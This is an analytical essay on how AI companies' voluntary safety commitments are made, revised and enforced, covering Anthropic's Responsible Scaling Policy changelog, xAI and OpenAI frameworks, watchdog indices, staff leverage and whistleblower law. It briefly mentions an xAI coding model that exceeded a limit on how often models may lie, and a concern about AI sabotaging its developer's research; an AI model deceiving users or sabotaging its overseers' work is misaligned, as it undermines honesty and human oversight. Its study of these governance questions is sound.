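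Suppose a strict pledge is worth 5 to a company, which loses 15 if it goes back on it, while a vague pledge is worth 3 and the company loses 2 if it goes back. A company that sees a 40% chance of having to go back can expect 5 − 0.4 × 15 = −1 from the strict pledge and 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 from the vague one, so it chooses the vague one. A company that sees a 10% chance expects 3.5 from the strict pledge and 2.8 from the vague one, so it chooses the strict one. The choice switches at a chance of about 15%. Strict pledges are then fairly informative, since only companies that expect to keep them make them.

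If critics doubled the penalty for breaking a strict pledge to 30, the changeover point would fall to about 7%. Strict pledges would become more reliable but rarer, and some careful companies would switch to vague ones because they couldn't predict the future. Critics could make strict pledges more common by also punishing vagueness and silence. If the penalty for either were 4, the company with the 40% risk would make the strict pledge after all, since it would lose 1 that way and 1.8 by being vague. It would still be quite likely to break the pledge, unless the penalty of 15 was enough to deter it when the time came.

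Critics who go after only the company that made the clearest promise encourage the others to stay vague. xAI gave its honesty limit as a number, so outsiders could see that its next model had exceeded it. They could not have shown a breach if xAI had only promised to "take honesty seriously".

Anthropic has moved in the direction this reasoning suggests. Karnofsky said that after seeing the effects of an overly rigid policy, he generally wanted "fewer commitments where we don't have a robust understanding" of what they could mean for the company. He would rather companies compete on the quality of their published risk assessments than on the wording of their policies. His main reason was that badly chosen commitments distort a company's work, and he could have reached the same conclusion even if nobody had complained.

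Still, the new wording reduces the penalty if Anthropic changes course again. Habryka observed that Anthropic had tried hard to disavow the usual social meaning of a commitment. He expected that if it later departed from its stated plans, employees would tell him that Karnofsky had written a post explaining that the plans were never commitments.

The incentive to promise less has limits, because promises attract recruits and goodwill, and a company that presents itself as more careful than its competitors has to make some careful commitments. Critics can also hold Anthropic's stricter recommendations for the whole industry against it, even though these are not promises it could break.

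### Judging changes on their merits

Karnofsky asked people to judge revisions on their merits, which implies that companies are penalized for revising a policy at all, rather than for making it worse. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," he wrote, but he did not want every change to be hard. A company that keeps a bad rule for fear of anger may follow it to the letter while ignoring its purpose. Karnofsky also worried that burdensome rules that achieve little would turn people against safety policies in general.

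Mowshowitz replied that people's anger "was exactly the enforcement mechanism". He thought that stating an aspiration makes a company more likely to act on it, but will not make the company follow through once it has decided not to. He also objected that Karnofsky was using the complaints about broken commitments as a further reason to stop making any.

A company that faced no penalty for changing its rules would keep only the ones it likes. Karnofsky says he would still like some friction when Anthropic revises its policy, though less than there was in this case. So the disagreement is partly about how much friction there should be, and partly about whether outsiders can direct it at the right changes.

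Critics can deter a company from weakening its safety commitments only if they can tell good rewrites from bad ones. Suppose they impose a penalty of 15 units whenever a rewrite looks bad to them. If they judge correctly 80% of the time, the expected penalty is 12 for a bad rewrite and 3 for a good one. If they are right 60% of the time, the figures are 9 and 6. If companies can explain bad rewrites so well that critics are right only half the time, the expected penalty is 7.5 for both, and it discourages improvements as much as backsliding.

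The experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz suggests that audiences take reasons into account, which gives Karnofsky's view some support. But the participants were lenient even though they could not check whether the president's new information was real, and a company can always find something new to cite.

Critics of an AI company can do somewhat better than survey participants, because they have time to read. Mowshowitz wrote separately about the broken commitments and the quality of the new policy, and other people could do the same. However, few seem to have taken up the question Karnofsky cares about. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, expected very little discussion of whether it was a good policy. He said he had three significant complaints about it himself and doubted that anyone on social media would raise them.

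Critics can also judge how a company makes a change, which takes less expertise than judging the change itself. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing its change early and thought it would have been much worse to alter the policy quietly just before a release. If critics consistently criticized quiet and last-minute changes more harshly than early ones, a company with a good reason would lose little by announcing its change early, while a company that wanted to get a particular model out would find that motive harder to hide.

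Audiences can also ask what the company has learned since it last affirmed the old rule. Anthropic republished its pause commitment in May 2025. Among the reasons it later gave for dropping it, the ambiguous laboratory trial may well have been new since then, but the lack of political support for strict regulation was not, at least to Karnofsky. An audience following his advice could accept the trial as grounds for a revision and still ask why the company repeated the promise when some of its own people already knew that political support was lacking.

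## Public version histories

People can object to a weakened safety commitment only if they find out about it. A public version history, which consists of a document's dated versions and usually a changelog, helps them do so. Outsiders can compare two versions, see which words the company removed, and check what it was about to release at the time. If the company gives a reason for a change, they can also test that reason later.

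### Detection and deterrence

A changelog helps outsiders detect a rewrite, but it may not deter the company from making one. Suppose a company would gain 10 by loosening a rule and lose 30 if critics noticed. If it edits the text quietly and has a one-in-five chance of being noticed, it expects to lose 6, so it goes ahead. If a changelog makes discovery certain, it expects to lose 30 and keeps the rule. But if it would lose only 5 when critics noticed, it loosens the rule even with a changelog. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 resembles the last case, since the company announced the change itself and evidently thought it could bear the reaction.

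A changelog also gives a company some reason to reinterpret a rule instead of editing it, since a new interpretation won't appear in the log.

### Anthropic's changelog

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) between September 2023 and July 2026. The changelog at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers all of them.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes that Anthropic recorded |
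|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Full tests after six months of improvements to a model instead of three; general testing requirements instead of fixed methods; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two AI research thresholds instead of one; a new threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no commitment to define the next level's tests in advance |
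| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | "Comprehensive rewrite", with a link to the reasons |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons |
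| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Stricter definition of the AI research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions |

Anthropic must record the differences between versions, but it has not promised to explain them. It usually does anyway, which gives critics reasoning they can challenge. Before version 2.2, for example, its ASL-3 security had to stop all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded a much wider group of insiders from that requirement. It explained that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's restrictions) than through theft. A critic could reply that a single thief could publish the stolen model for everyone.

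Anthropic's note on version 3.0, the biggest change to its policy, is one of the shortest in the version history. It has two sentences, and the second is a link to a separate post. At the start of July 2026, Anthropic's policy page offered copies with the edits marked for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable, but without one, readers who wanted to know what had been removed had to compare the texts themselves, trust Anthropic's summary, or wait for specialists such as GovAI to do so.

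The policy page also includes information that a list of edits would omit. When Anthropic published version 2.0, it reported four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin it had promised. The new version relaxed both rules. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay is hardly alarming. But a reader who saw only that the testing interval had grown from three months to six would not have known that Anthropic had just missed the shorter one.

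### What a reader can learn by comparing two versions

Version 3.4 came six weeks after version 3.3. Both include a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Under version 3.3, whose wording dates from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), AI capabilities would have to improve at twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Under version 3.4, the pace would also have to be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such help.

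Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year and would now have slowed to 5 without AI's help. If AI keeps it at 10, the company has arguably reached the old threshold, because 10 is twice 5. To reach the new threshold, progress would have to run at 20 points a year. Anthropic changed the wording with this kind of case in mind, reasoning that if progress is only holding steady, there may be little reason to expect the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect.

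Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for an outside review, Anthropic must commission one only if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Its two remaining commitments to delay development also apply only to such models. A careful reader can therefore work out that making the threshold harder to reach postpones the review requirement and both commitments to delay.

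Judging whether the new wording made any practical difference takes inside access. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report that leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw a private version and other unpublished data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, one week after the new wording took effect, was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

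Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. METR's wider investigation took eleven weeks, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 lies well inside that range, so even people with access to the data could not be sure whether the models had crossed it.

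Sometimes a reader can see every changed word and still not know whether the rule became stricter. Anthropic wrote that version 3.3 revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The old threshold covered AI that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team of experts to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one requires only damage comparable to COVID-19, which makes it easier to reach, but the AI must now be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, from designing the agent to spreading it, which makes it harder. Judging which change matters more requires knowing how such weapons programmes fail.

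### Changes that outsiders noticed first

Readers have sometimes found problems in these documents before the companies acknowledged them. Anthropic said it wrote version 3.1 after readers noticed unclear language in version 3.0. The threshold for AI research referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first. The choice matters because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress.

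One outside reader understood Anthropic's 2023 policy to require stricter safeguards once a model could complete half of a set of tasks testing its ability to act on its own, even if it succeeded only one time in ten. In a report on its tests in May 2024, Anthropic treated the same result as an early warning. The reader acknowledged that the old threshold might have been too low, but argued that Anthropic should have amended the policy before moving the threshold. That October, in version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic formally made the threshold a checkpoint that would prompt further tests.

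OpenAI published a list of changes with its April 2025 framework. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, soon pointed out that the list didn't mention that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. Outsiders could discover this only because the earlier framework was still available and someone compared the two. A changelog is a useful guide to what the company thinks is important, but a reader who relies on it alone will miss any changes the company overlooked or preferred not to mention.

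Google DeepMind numbers and dates the versions of its framework, so readers can tell when it has changed, but they need the earlier text to see how much of it remains.

### Small steps and separate documents

A company can weaken a commitment substantially without any single change that would alarm a reader. If each of eight revisions made a rule 10% weaker, the rule would keep about 43% of its original strength, but someone who compared only adjacent versions would never see a change larger than 10%. Anthropic's eight revisions did not follow this pattern overall, since several added duties, but its thresholds for AI research show how a series of changes can add up.

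Anthropic introduced the first of these thresholds in October 2024. By March 2025 it had two, and a model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that its newest model had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published version 3.0. By April the entry-level threshold was gone. A threshold would now be crossed only if a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI doubled the pace of progress. In July Anthropic made the second condition harder to meet.

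No changelog entry mentions that the entry-level threshold was removed. Anthropic did keep a separate category for the danger that most concerned it at that level, an AI sabotaging the company's own work. It has also started to collect its changes in one place. The contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) include a section, with five headings, on how the policy has changed since the previous report. This would help someone who reads only the Risk Reports, though the section doesn't go back as far as the promises of 2023.

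Some changes happen in other documents. Anthropic keeps the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap separate from the RSP, with their own update log and an archive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of the company's goal to outperform its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks, along with the target date of 1 January 2027. It records that Anthropic met the goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. Outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it says it did. However, the log also shows that Anthropic removed some material on data retention on 5 May, and the company's policy page has no entry for that date.

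Companies also write separate documents to comply with the law. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had supplemented its RSP with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that had no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Whether or not the complaint is fair, someone following only the RSP changelog would not see changes to the other framework. Readers have had the same difficulty with OpenAI since it published a second framework in May 2026.

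The most important recent news about Anthropic's policy appeared in its prospectus. In the first version, filed on 26 October 2026, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had determined that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also deleted a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

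Zinner found no separate announcement of this in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August Risk Report. Anthropic had no reason to record it in the RSP changelog, because the policy's wording had not changed. The day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in a report on its newest released model that the model probably did not meet the threshold and that the company would soon publish more about the acceleration. This and the statement in the filing can both be true, because the filing concerns the company's whole programme rather than a single model. But together they leave it unclear whether the rules for models past the threshold apply yet, and Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications.

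### When the text stays the same

xAI's 2025 limit on how often its models may lie is a harder case for a version history. When xAI released a coding model that exceeded the limit, it argued that the limit did not apply to coding models and left the wording alone. Even a perfect changelog would have had nothing to record.

xAI may have sincerely believed that a test of honesty in conversation had little to do with writing software. But if it had written that exemption into the framework before the release, outsiders could have asked why a coding assistant should be allowed to lie more often, and later readers would know that the limit covers only some of xAI's models. As things stood, the framework looked stricter than the company's practice.

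A company could log its interpretations of a policy as well as its edits. Anthropic partly did this in version 3.4 of its policy, when it explained in the changelog how it had answered a disputed question about its own threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, but the company has not committed to publishing each decision. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. If a company published a list of its interpretations, each dated before the release it affected, outsiders could spot a convenient new interpretation about as easily as an edit.

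### Two attempts to keep score

Outside monitors can catch some of what a company's own records miss. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far sixteen companies had kept commitments they began making in 2023. The researchers divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave a point only where they found enough evidence in material the companies had released by the end of 2024.

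OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had joined only in July 2024. The average score was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, yet a company that guarded its weights well and said nothing about it would have scored zero on weight security. Companies also have good reasons to keep quiet about their security. The scores also don't show whether a company acted because of its commitments or would have done the same without them. The study was a one-time count, so it can't show whether a company was improving or backing away. Wang and colleagues did notice that companies often retire documents or bury them in their websites, which makes such changes harder to track.

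The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses AI companies about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Summer 2026 edition, covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts used this evidence, sorted under 37 indicators, to grade each company in six areas. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

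The summary finding groups quite different changes together. OpenAI added a conditional exception in 2025, and Anthropic removed most of its pause commitment in 2026. The grades also depend heavily on judgement, because each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential.

The institute is also an advocate in the debate it is grading. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company took part in the institute's survey. These two indicators probably move the grades only a little, but they reward companies for agreeing or cooperating with the institute. The finding about pause pledges is less vulnerable to this problem, since anyone can check it against the old and new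 frameworks.

Anthropic received an overall grade of C+ in the winter 2025 edition, before it dropped its pause commitment, and again in summer 2026, when it ranked first. The overall grade averages six areas, so it can stay the same when a company drops one important promise. Someone who followed only the grades would have missed the change.

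## What staff expect and what they can enforce

Employees often know whether a company is keeping a safety commitment before outsiders could learn it from a document. They can make the commitment harder to drop by objecting, resigning or talking to journalists. Some also took their jobs partly because of the commitment, so they lose something if the company rewrites it.

### How a published goal works inside a company

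Making a model hard to jailbreak takes work from many teams with different managers. Karnofsky says that at Anthropic, researchers had to develop classifiers, filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decided who could have an exemption, and made sure that partner companies offering Anthropic's models ran the same filters. If one team had treated its part as optional, the other teams' work could have been wasted.

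Karnofsky thinks the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) got these teams to cooperate because it made the goal common knowledge. Everyone knew that the company had publicly declared it, and knew that everyone else knew. An engineer who had to delay a feature for the filters had reason to cooperate even if she wasn't convinced that novices might build biological weapons, because she knew her manager wouldn't support her if she refused. The Responsible Scaling Officer also followed decisions across the company that could weaken the filters. Karnofsky, who advised the officer, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this robust without something like the RSP, though he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

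Internal pressure can work even when the company is free to revise its commitments. Karnofsky doubts that staff ever put the RSP's goals above everything else, even when the text threatened a pause. In his view, the RSP worked because anyone who endangered a public goal met resistance and might have to answer to senior people. He expects the goals in the newer Frontier Safety Roadmap to work in a similar way, through embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews. But this pressure depends on leaders' support. It can stop a product manager from quietly weakening a filter, but it will do much less when the chief executive wants to drop the goal.

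The RSP's effect on security was more mixed. It led Anthropic to build up its security staff and to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. But employees disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard required protection against technically skilled colleagues who were authorised to handle the weights. Karnofsky worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from duller improvements that would have made the whole company more secure.

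Karnofsky led the drafting of the current policy and is married to Anthropic's president, so his account needs independent support, and there isn't much. The Future of Life Institute counted Anthropic's filters among the industry's constructive attempts at safety, but this doesn't show that the RSP was responsible for them. Comparing companies doesn't settle the question either. In the institute's Summer 2026 grades, xAI, which has a framework, scored lower overall than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published none. The institute attributed the Chinese companies' scores largely to Chinese regulation.

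### Pressure on the people who judge risk

If a commitment carries a severe penalty, the penalty can influence the judgement of whether the commitment has been triggered. Under the old RSP, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would probably have needed security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching that level of capability within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that security in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. Concluding that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have meant calling for something close to a pause. This created the pressure on testing that Karnofsky described, and he says there was similar pressure to find that the safeguards were on track.

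This pressure can change a finding even if nobody lies. Suppose a team thinks there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that missing a real crossing would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm of staying silent is 40 units, so the team should declare a crossing if that means adding filters that do 20 units of harm, but not if it means a long pause that does 70. With the same evidence, the team would tell the public that the model had crossed the threshold in the first case and that it had not in the second.

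Anthropic's record is consistent with this account. It adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and those protections were achievable. In November 2026, nine months after removing most of its commitment to pause, it said it had met its threshold for AI research. But its models had also improved over those months, so the lighter penalty may not have influenced the announcement. OpenAI is a partial counterexample, since it declared that Astra had reached its Critical level even though its framework called for a halt. But OpenAI could decide for itself which safeguards would end the halt, so its penalty may have been lighter than it looked.

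Karnofsky concluded that companies should set ambitious but achievable goals, because these produce better results than goals far out of reach. Staff preparing for the old policy's higher levels could only gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements didn't apply soon. His solution would probably make risk assessments more honest, because staff could report a 40% risk without stopping the company. But a finding of 40%, or even 90%, might then have no automatic consequence.

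### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to this. His sources were half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that its regular budget was far below 20% and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra computing power. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

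One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing a year. If the pledge meant 20% every year, the team would get 80 units over four years. If it meant 20 units in total, OpenAI could provide 5 a year, or 2 a year for three years and 14 in the last. On the second reading, nobody could have shown by May 2024 that OpenAI had breached its pledge. Employees asking for more computing could cite the public promise, but it gave them no figure to compare with that quarter's budget.

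Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. In November 2023 he voted, as a board member, to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never went back to work. Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power became worse after this, while another said the team had faced it from the start.

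Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months. That August, Fortune (2024) listed further departures, including that of OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

At the end of 2024, OpenAI told Rosie Campbell that it was dissolving her group, the AGI Readiness Team, and she left because she saw few opportunities to do the work she wanted. She described this in court in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

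The resignations drew public attention to the shortfall, but they did not get the team its computing power. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company would concentrate on testing the models it was developing rather than on theories about future ones. The people who left had also been the most likely to keep asking about the 20%.

### When a threat to leave is credible

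The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members of a declining organisation can respond. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Voice is stronger when managers believe that members will leave if ignored.

Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* recounts that hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to quit after the board fired Altman in November 2023. Altman returned, and several of the directors who had removed him left the board. The staff had leverage because they acted together, the company could not function without them, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. But they used it to defend the chief executive against the people with the formal power to restrain him. Employees may not protect a safety commitment if they prefer a leader who wants to move faster.

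The safety researchers who left in 2024 went separately, and a company can often replace people who leave one at a time. If 2% of Anthropic's staff, or about 110 people, resigned over a rewritten safety commitment and each cost $3 million to replace, the total would be about $330 million. That is less than two days' revenue at the rate of its third quarter of 2026. The company would lose far more if it needed those people to finish its next model. Safety researchers are probably the most likely to resign over a safety commitment, but their absence would seldom delay a release.

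Shares also affect whether an employee leaves. Vested shares, which the employee has fully earned, make leaving easier because they provide money to live on, while unvested shares make it harder because the employee would have to give them up. Kahn reports that OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that they could lose even their vested shares if they broke it, refused to sign it or acknowledged that it existed. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that it was changing the paperwork. Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their shares, so the threat suppressed criticism to some extent even though OpenAI had never carried it out.

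The problem extended beyond OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonably well, but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

There is little public sign that anyone left Anthropic over its February 2026 rewrite. Most staff may have agreed with the change, and many had been able to follow the discussion for months. Those who disagreed may have had nowhere better to go, since no leading rival had made a firmer promise, or may have decided they could do more good by staying. That is a reasonable choice for each of them, but it gives the company little reason to fear losing staff over the next rewrite.

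### What staff have asked for in public

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, but wanted the option if it ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

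A small share of employees signed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count from the first day, based on LinkedIn employee numbers. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind unit. Senior staff signed at higher rates, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

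Since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, it is poor evidence that staff will stand up to management. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous in a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication. If that many people withheld their names from a request their employers supported, fewer would probably put their names to a complaint that their employer had weakened its framework.

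The statement's signatories also wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that no individual actor was willing to stop alone. Anthropic had given much the same reason when it dropped its pause commitment five months earlier. Employees who believe this are unlikely to resign when their company abandons a promise to stop alone, because they never expected it to keep that promise.

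In another letter that year, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees made a more direct demand, urging their leaders to support Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon. They wanted both companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The signatories thought officials were trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. That tactic, they wrote, "only works if none of us know where the others stand", quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They were trying to create common knowledge across rival companies, as the RSP had done among Anthropic's departments.

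Staff can win a commitment by protesting, but the company may drop it after some of the protesters have left. Google's staff won a weapons pledge in 2018. By the time Google dropped it, some of those staff had presumably left, and the rest would have had to organise again to defend it.

### What an employee who relied on a commitment can claim

Suppose an engineer turned down a better-paid job in 2024 to join Anthropic because it had committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Two years later the company drops the commitment. Her legal position depends partly on how courts treat workplace policies an employer announces on its own initiative. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, the leading case is the state supreme court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000).

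In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other work if it eliminated their jobs. It said it would keep this policy "so long as" no change materially affected its business plan. In January 1990 it warned them that the policy might not last. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end in April 1992, so that it could compete more flexibly. Sixty former managers sued. Most had signed away their claims in return for benefits, but a federal trial court ruled for the eight who had not. The federal appeals court then asked California's highest court whether an employer could end such a policy before the stated condition had occurred.

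The judges decided by four votes to three that the employer could withdraw the policy. They accepted that a policy of this kind can become part of an employment contract when staff keep working in response to it. But if it has no definite end, the employer may withdraw it after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without taking away benefits that employees have already earned, such as a pension. Employees who then continue to work accept the new terms. The federal appeals court applied this answer in its own *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* decision and ruled against the eight managers.

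The managers had argued that if Pacific Bell could cancel the policy whenever it liked, it had promised them nothing. The majority disagreed, because the company had to follow the policy while it was in force, and limits such as reasonable notice kept the promise from being illusory. This closely matches the difference between breaching a commitment and rewriting it. The managers could have sued if Pacific Bell had dismissed them in 1988 in breach of the policy, but they had no claim once it had properly withdrawn the policy.

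Chief Justice Ronald George, dissenting, thought the company should have waited for the condition it had set. Pacific Bell had told its managers that the condition was not an "easy out" and referred to a serious financial situation, and it chose not to argue in court that one existed. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, a promise would be "only as good as the employer's desire to keep the promise". He noted that employers offer job security in good times to keep staff, who need it in bad times. Anthropic's pause commitment was similar. It helped with recruitment when a pause was remote and became a burden as the higher thresholds approached.

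Courts in some other states agree with George. In 1999 Arizona's highest court held that once a policy in an employee handbook has become part of the contract, an employer can't change it without the employees' agreement. The employer had reserved the right to amend the handbook. Ten days after changing its rule, it laid off the workers who later sued.

The engineer would have a weaker case than the managers in *Asmus*, who had relied on a promise about their own jobs, while Anthropic's commitment concerned how it would develop its models. She would first have to show that staff reasonably understood the RSP as part of their contracts. She could cite Anthropic employees who described it to outsiders as binding, but they could have believed that without thinking Anthropic owed the commitment to them personally. Even if she succeeded, Anthropic could reply that it had kept the commitment for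 more than two years and had a published procedure for changing it. Her best argument would be lack of notice, because Pacific Bell announced its change about six months ahead, while Anthropic published its new policy on the day it took effect. Anthropic would answer that its staff had seen drafts for months. If she was still working there in the spring, she had probably accepted the new policy by staying.

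A contract could give an employee a much better claim. For example, a company could agree that if it weakened its pause commitment without ninety days' notice, anyone who resigned in response would keep their unvested shares. If 300 people each had $2 million of such shares, weakening the commitment could cost the company $600 million. The company could still pay and go ahead, and people who already wanted to leave might hope for such a change. But the clause would make the threat of resignation more credible, and staff could enforce it in court without having to prove that a safety framework was part of their contracts.

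### Reporting a breach

Employees have stronger legal protection when they report that a company is breaching its framework. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, a large developer that breaches its published framework breaks the law. The act bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation, or using contracts to silence them. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law. Someone at OpenAI who thought that GPT-5.3-Codex should have triggered stricter safeguards might be protected, even though the company read the framework's wording differently.

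The act covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations to the authorities. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists, so it would not have protected Kahn's sources for talking to him. OpenAI's computing pledge was not part of a safety framework, so breaking it would probably not have breached one.

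Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company and keep them informed about the response. Such channels are only useful if staff trust them. In the institute's 2026 index, three of the four indicators under governance and accountability concern whistleblowing. Anthropic received a B in that area, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+, while the other five companies scored D- or lower. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

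The act gives much less help to an employee who sees a draft removing a commitment. A company that properly replaces its framework has not breached it, so she has no violation to report. She could still go to the attorney general if she had reasonable cause to believe the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public, but a proposed change of wording would seldom be enough to show that. She could give the public earlier notice than Anthropic gave in February 2026 by sending the draft to a newspaper, but she would risk her job.

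## What the pauses and delays of 2026 show

In 2024 Hermle and Leicht predicted that AI companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models and training runs, although no outsider could have forced them to. These delays are the best evidence yet of how the companies behave when caution puts them at a disadvantage. It is less clear how much their published commitments influenced these decisions.

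### Why outsiders learn more from costly acts

A costly signal is an act that reveals something about the sender because a different kind of sender would not have made the sacrifice it requires. Cheap talk does not, because any sender could easily say the same thing.

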